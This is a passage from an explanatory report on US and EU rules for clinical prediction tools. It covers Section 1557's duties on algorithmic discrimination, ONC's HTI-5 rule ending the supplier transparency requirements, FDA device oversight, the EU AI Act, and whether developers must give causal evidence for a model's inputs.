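- For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, so a hospital that still used the old childbirth calculator would have to identify it and deal with the risk. The hospital would not automatically have to stop using the calculator, because the rule does not ban race as an input.

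The duty to search has a large gap. A hospital looking for tools with race among their inputs would have missed the cost-based risk score, which did not use race. It would also miss a neural network that recognises race from an X-ray. The general ban still applies to both tools, but only after someone discovers the harm.

Law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* notes that the rule does not specify how often hospitals must check a tool, and that it excludes tools for scheduling, staffing and medical coding. Scheduling can also affect care. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. California's attorney general believes this kind of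 use could violate state law.

#### The ruling on gender identity

The 2024 regulation also treated discrimination based on gender identity as a form of sex discrimination. On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi ruled that HHS had exceeded its authority and voided parts of the regulation to the extent that they treated gender identity this way. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force.

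HHS says it will continue to enforce protections against discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, age and disability, along with the sex discrimination protections that the ruling left in place. Hospitals must therefore still look for tools that use sex. But HHS will not pursue a complaint based on gender identity if, for example, a screening tool reads only a male-or-female field and never invites a transgender man for cervical screening.

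### The end of the 31 facts

To comply with section 92.210, a hospital has to know what goes into the software it buys. From January 2025, a federal certification rule required suppliers of health record software to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they included. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main subjects: who built and paid for the tool, whom it was meant for, its known risks, training data, validation and performance, and monitoring plans. Suppliers could mark some entries as unavailable, including those on external validation, so they had to disclose that a test was missing but did not have to run it.

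On 26 October 2026, ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule known as HTI-5. The rule ends this duty and another that required suppliers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication on 28 October, which is Sunday 27 December, though Nonalgorithmic gives it as Monday 28 December. A few other parts of the rule start on 1 January 2027, but ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had scheduled the change to predictive tools for the main effective date. As of early December 2026, the duty therefore remains in force for about three more weeks.

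#### The government's reasons

In the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in December 2025, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the 31 facts, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at them. It had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but found no sign of such benefits. It also considered it unfair to burden certified suppliers with requirements that other companies selling similar AI did not have to meet, and thought that removing them would encourage innovation. The proposal also followed a presidential order to review AI rules that might hold back American companies.

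The point about unequal treatment is reasonable. Extending the duty to other companies would also solve that problem, but ONC says it lacks the authority to do so. The evidence about use is weak because the facts had been available for less than a year and hospitals had no reason to publish a record of who read them.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the headline saving is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely (108.1 / 0.07 ≈ 1,544 million). This figure covers the whole rule. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The headline figure therefore does not show how much suppliers will save by no longer providing the 31 facts.

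#### The objections

A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety, rather than bedside clinicians. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of health record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes but was still studying the details.

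The California Department of Justice had been investigating the use of such tools since 2022. Many hospitals told it that they could not see how the models worked and relied on suppliers' assurances that the tools were unbiased. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether bias remained. The department also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 responding members rated transparency as important. Coalition members are probably more interested in transparency than most people, but the survey suggests that some people would read the information.

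Its strongest objection is that HTI-5 makes section 92.210 harder to comply with. That section of the nondiscrimination rule requires a hospital to find out whether its tools use race or sex, and HTI-5 ends the supplier's duty to tell the hospital. Yet ONC defends ending that duty partly on the grounds that the same rule and the FDA already deal with the safety of algorithms.

Many hospitals will be affected. In a 2023 survey analysed by Paige Nong and colleagues, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% got models from their supplier of patient-record software, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. A hospital can still use its purchase contract to require the supplier to disclose the 31 facts, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

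### Medical device rules

The FDA does not review many of the tools in electronic health records. A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis for its advice, as long as it does not analyse images or signals. Software that reads X-rays is a medical device, but companies can often get it cleared, usually without a randomised trial, by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

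In January 2025, draft FDA guidance recommended that companies report how AI devices perform in different demographic groups. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues examined the public summaries of 692 AI devices authorised up to 2023 and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Companies may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, but hospitals cannot see it. Rules for generative AI, which includes chatbots, are at an earlier stage. The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

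The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats medical software as high-risk if an outside body must assess it under European device law, as is required for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. Developers of such systems will have to use data that represent the intended patients and examine the data for biases that could harm health or cause discrimination. They may process data on race for this purpose under strict conditions. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data. This addresses part of the problem of models that change the records they later learn from, but a model that developers retrain occasionally may not count as one that keeps learning.

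These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The act originally set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act under which most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

### No general requirement for causal evidence

None of these standards and laws requires the developer of a prediction model to show why a feature predicts the outcome. Device regulators come closest in their international guidance on medical software, which the FDA adopted in 2017 and European guidance largely follows. Under this guidance, developers should show a "valid clinical association" between the software's output and the patient's condition. The pneumonia model's asthma rule might have met that standard, because the association was real.

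If developers submitted that model today to decide which pneumonia patients could go home, the main requirements would have these effects:

| Requirement | Relevant question | Would it expose the problem with asthma? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Which treatments did patients receive, and how did the researchers deal with them? | Possibly, if the data included intensive care and a reader saw the connection |
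| PROBAST+AI | Do the patients in the study match those the model is for? | Possibly, because all of them were in hospital and the model would send some home |
| Section 92.210 | Does the tool use race, sex, age or disability, and could it discriminate? | Probably not, unless someone counted asthma as a disability |
| Device guidance | Is the output associated with the patient's condition? | No |
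| EU AI Act, once it applies | Do the data represent the intended patients, and could they be biased? | Only if the developers asked how treatment had affected the deaths |

Regulators can ask for a trial of a risky device, and a good trial would probably reveal that patients with asthma were dying at home. Such a trial is often enough. Requiring proof that every input has a causal role would be excessive for a model that only forecasts how many beds a hospital will need.

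The case for requiring causal evidence is much stronger when a low score leads staff to withhold care. A hospital can ask for this evidence in the same contract as the 31 facts. For the pneumonia model, the contract would have to make the developers state what care low-risk patients received in the training data and what evidence shows they would be safe without it.
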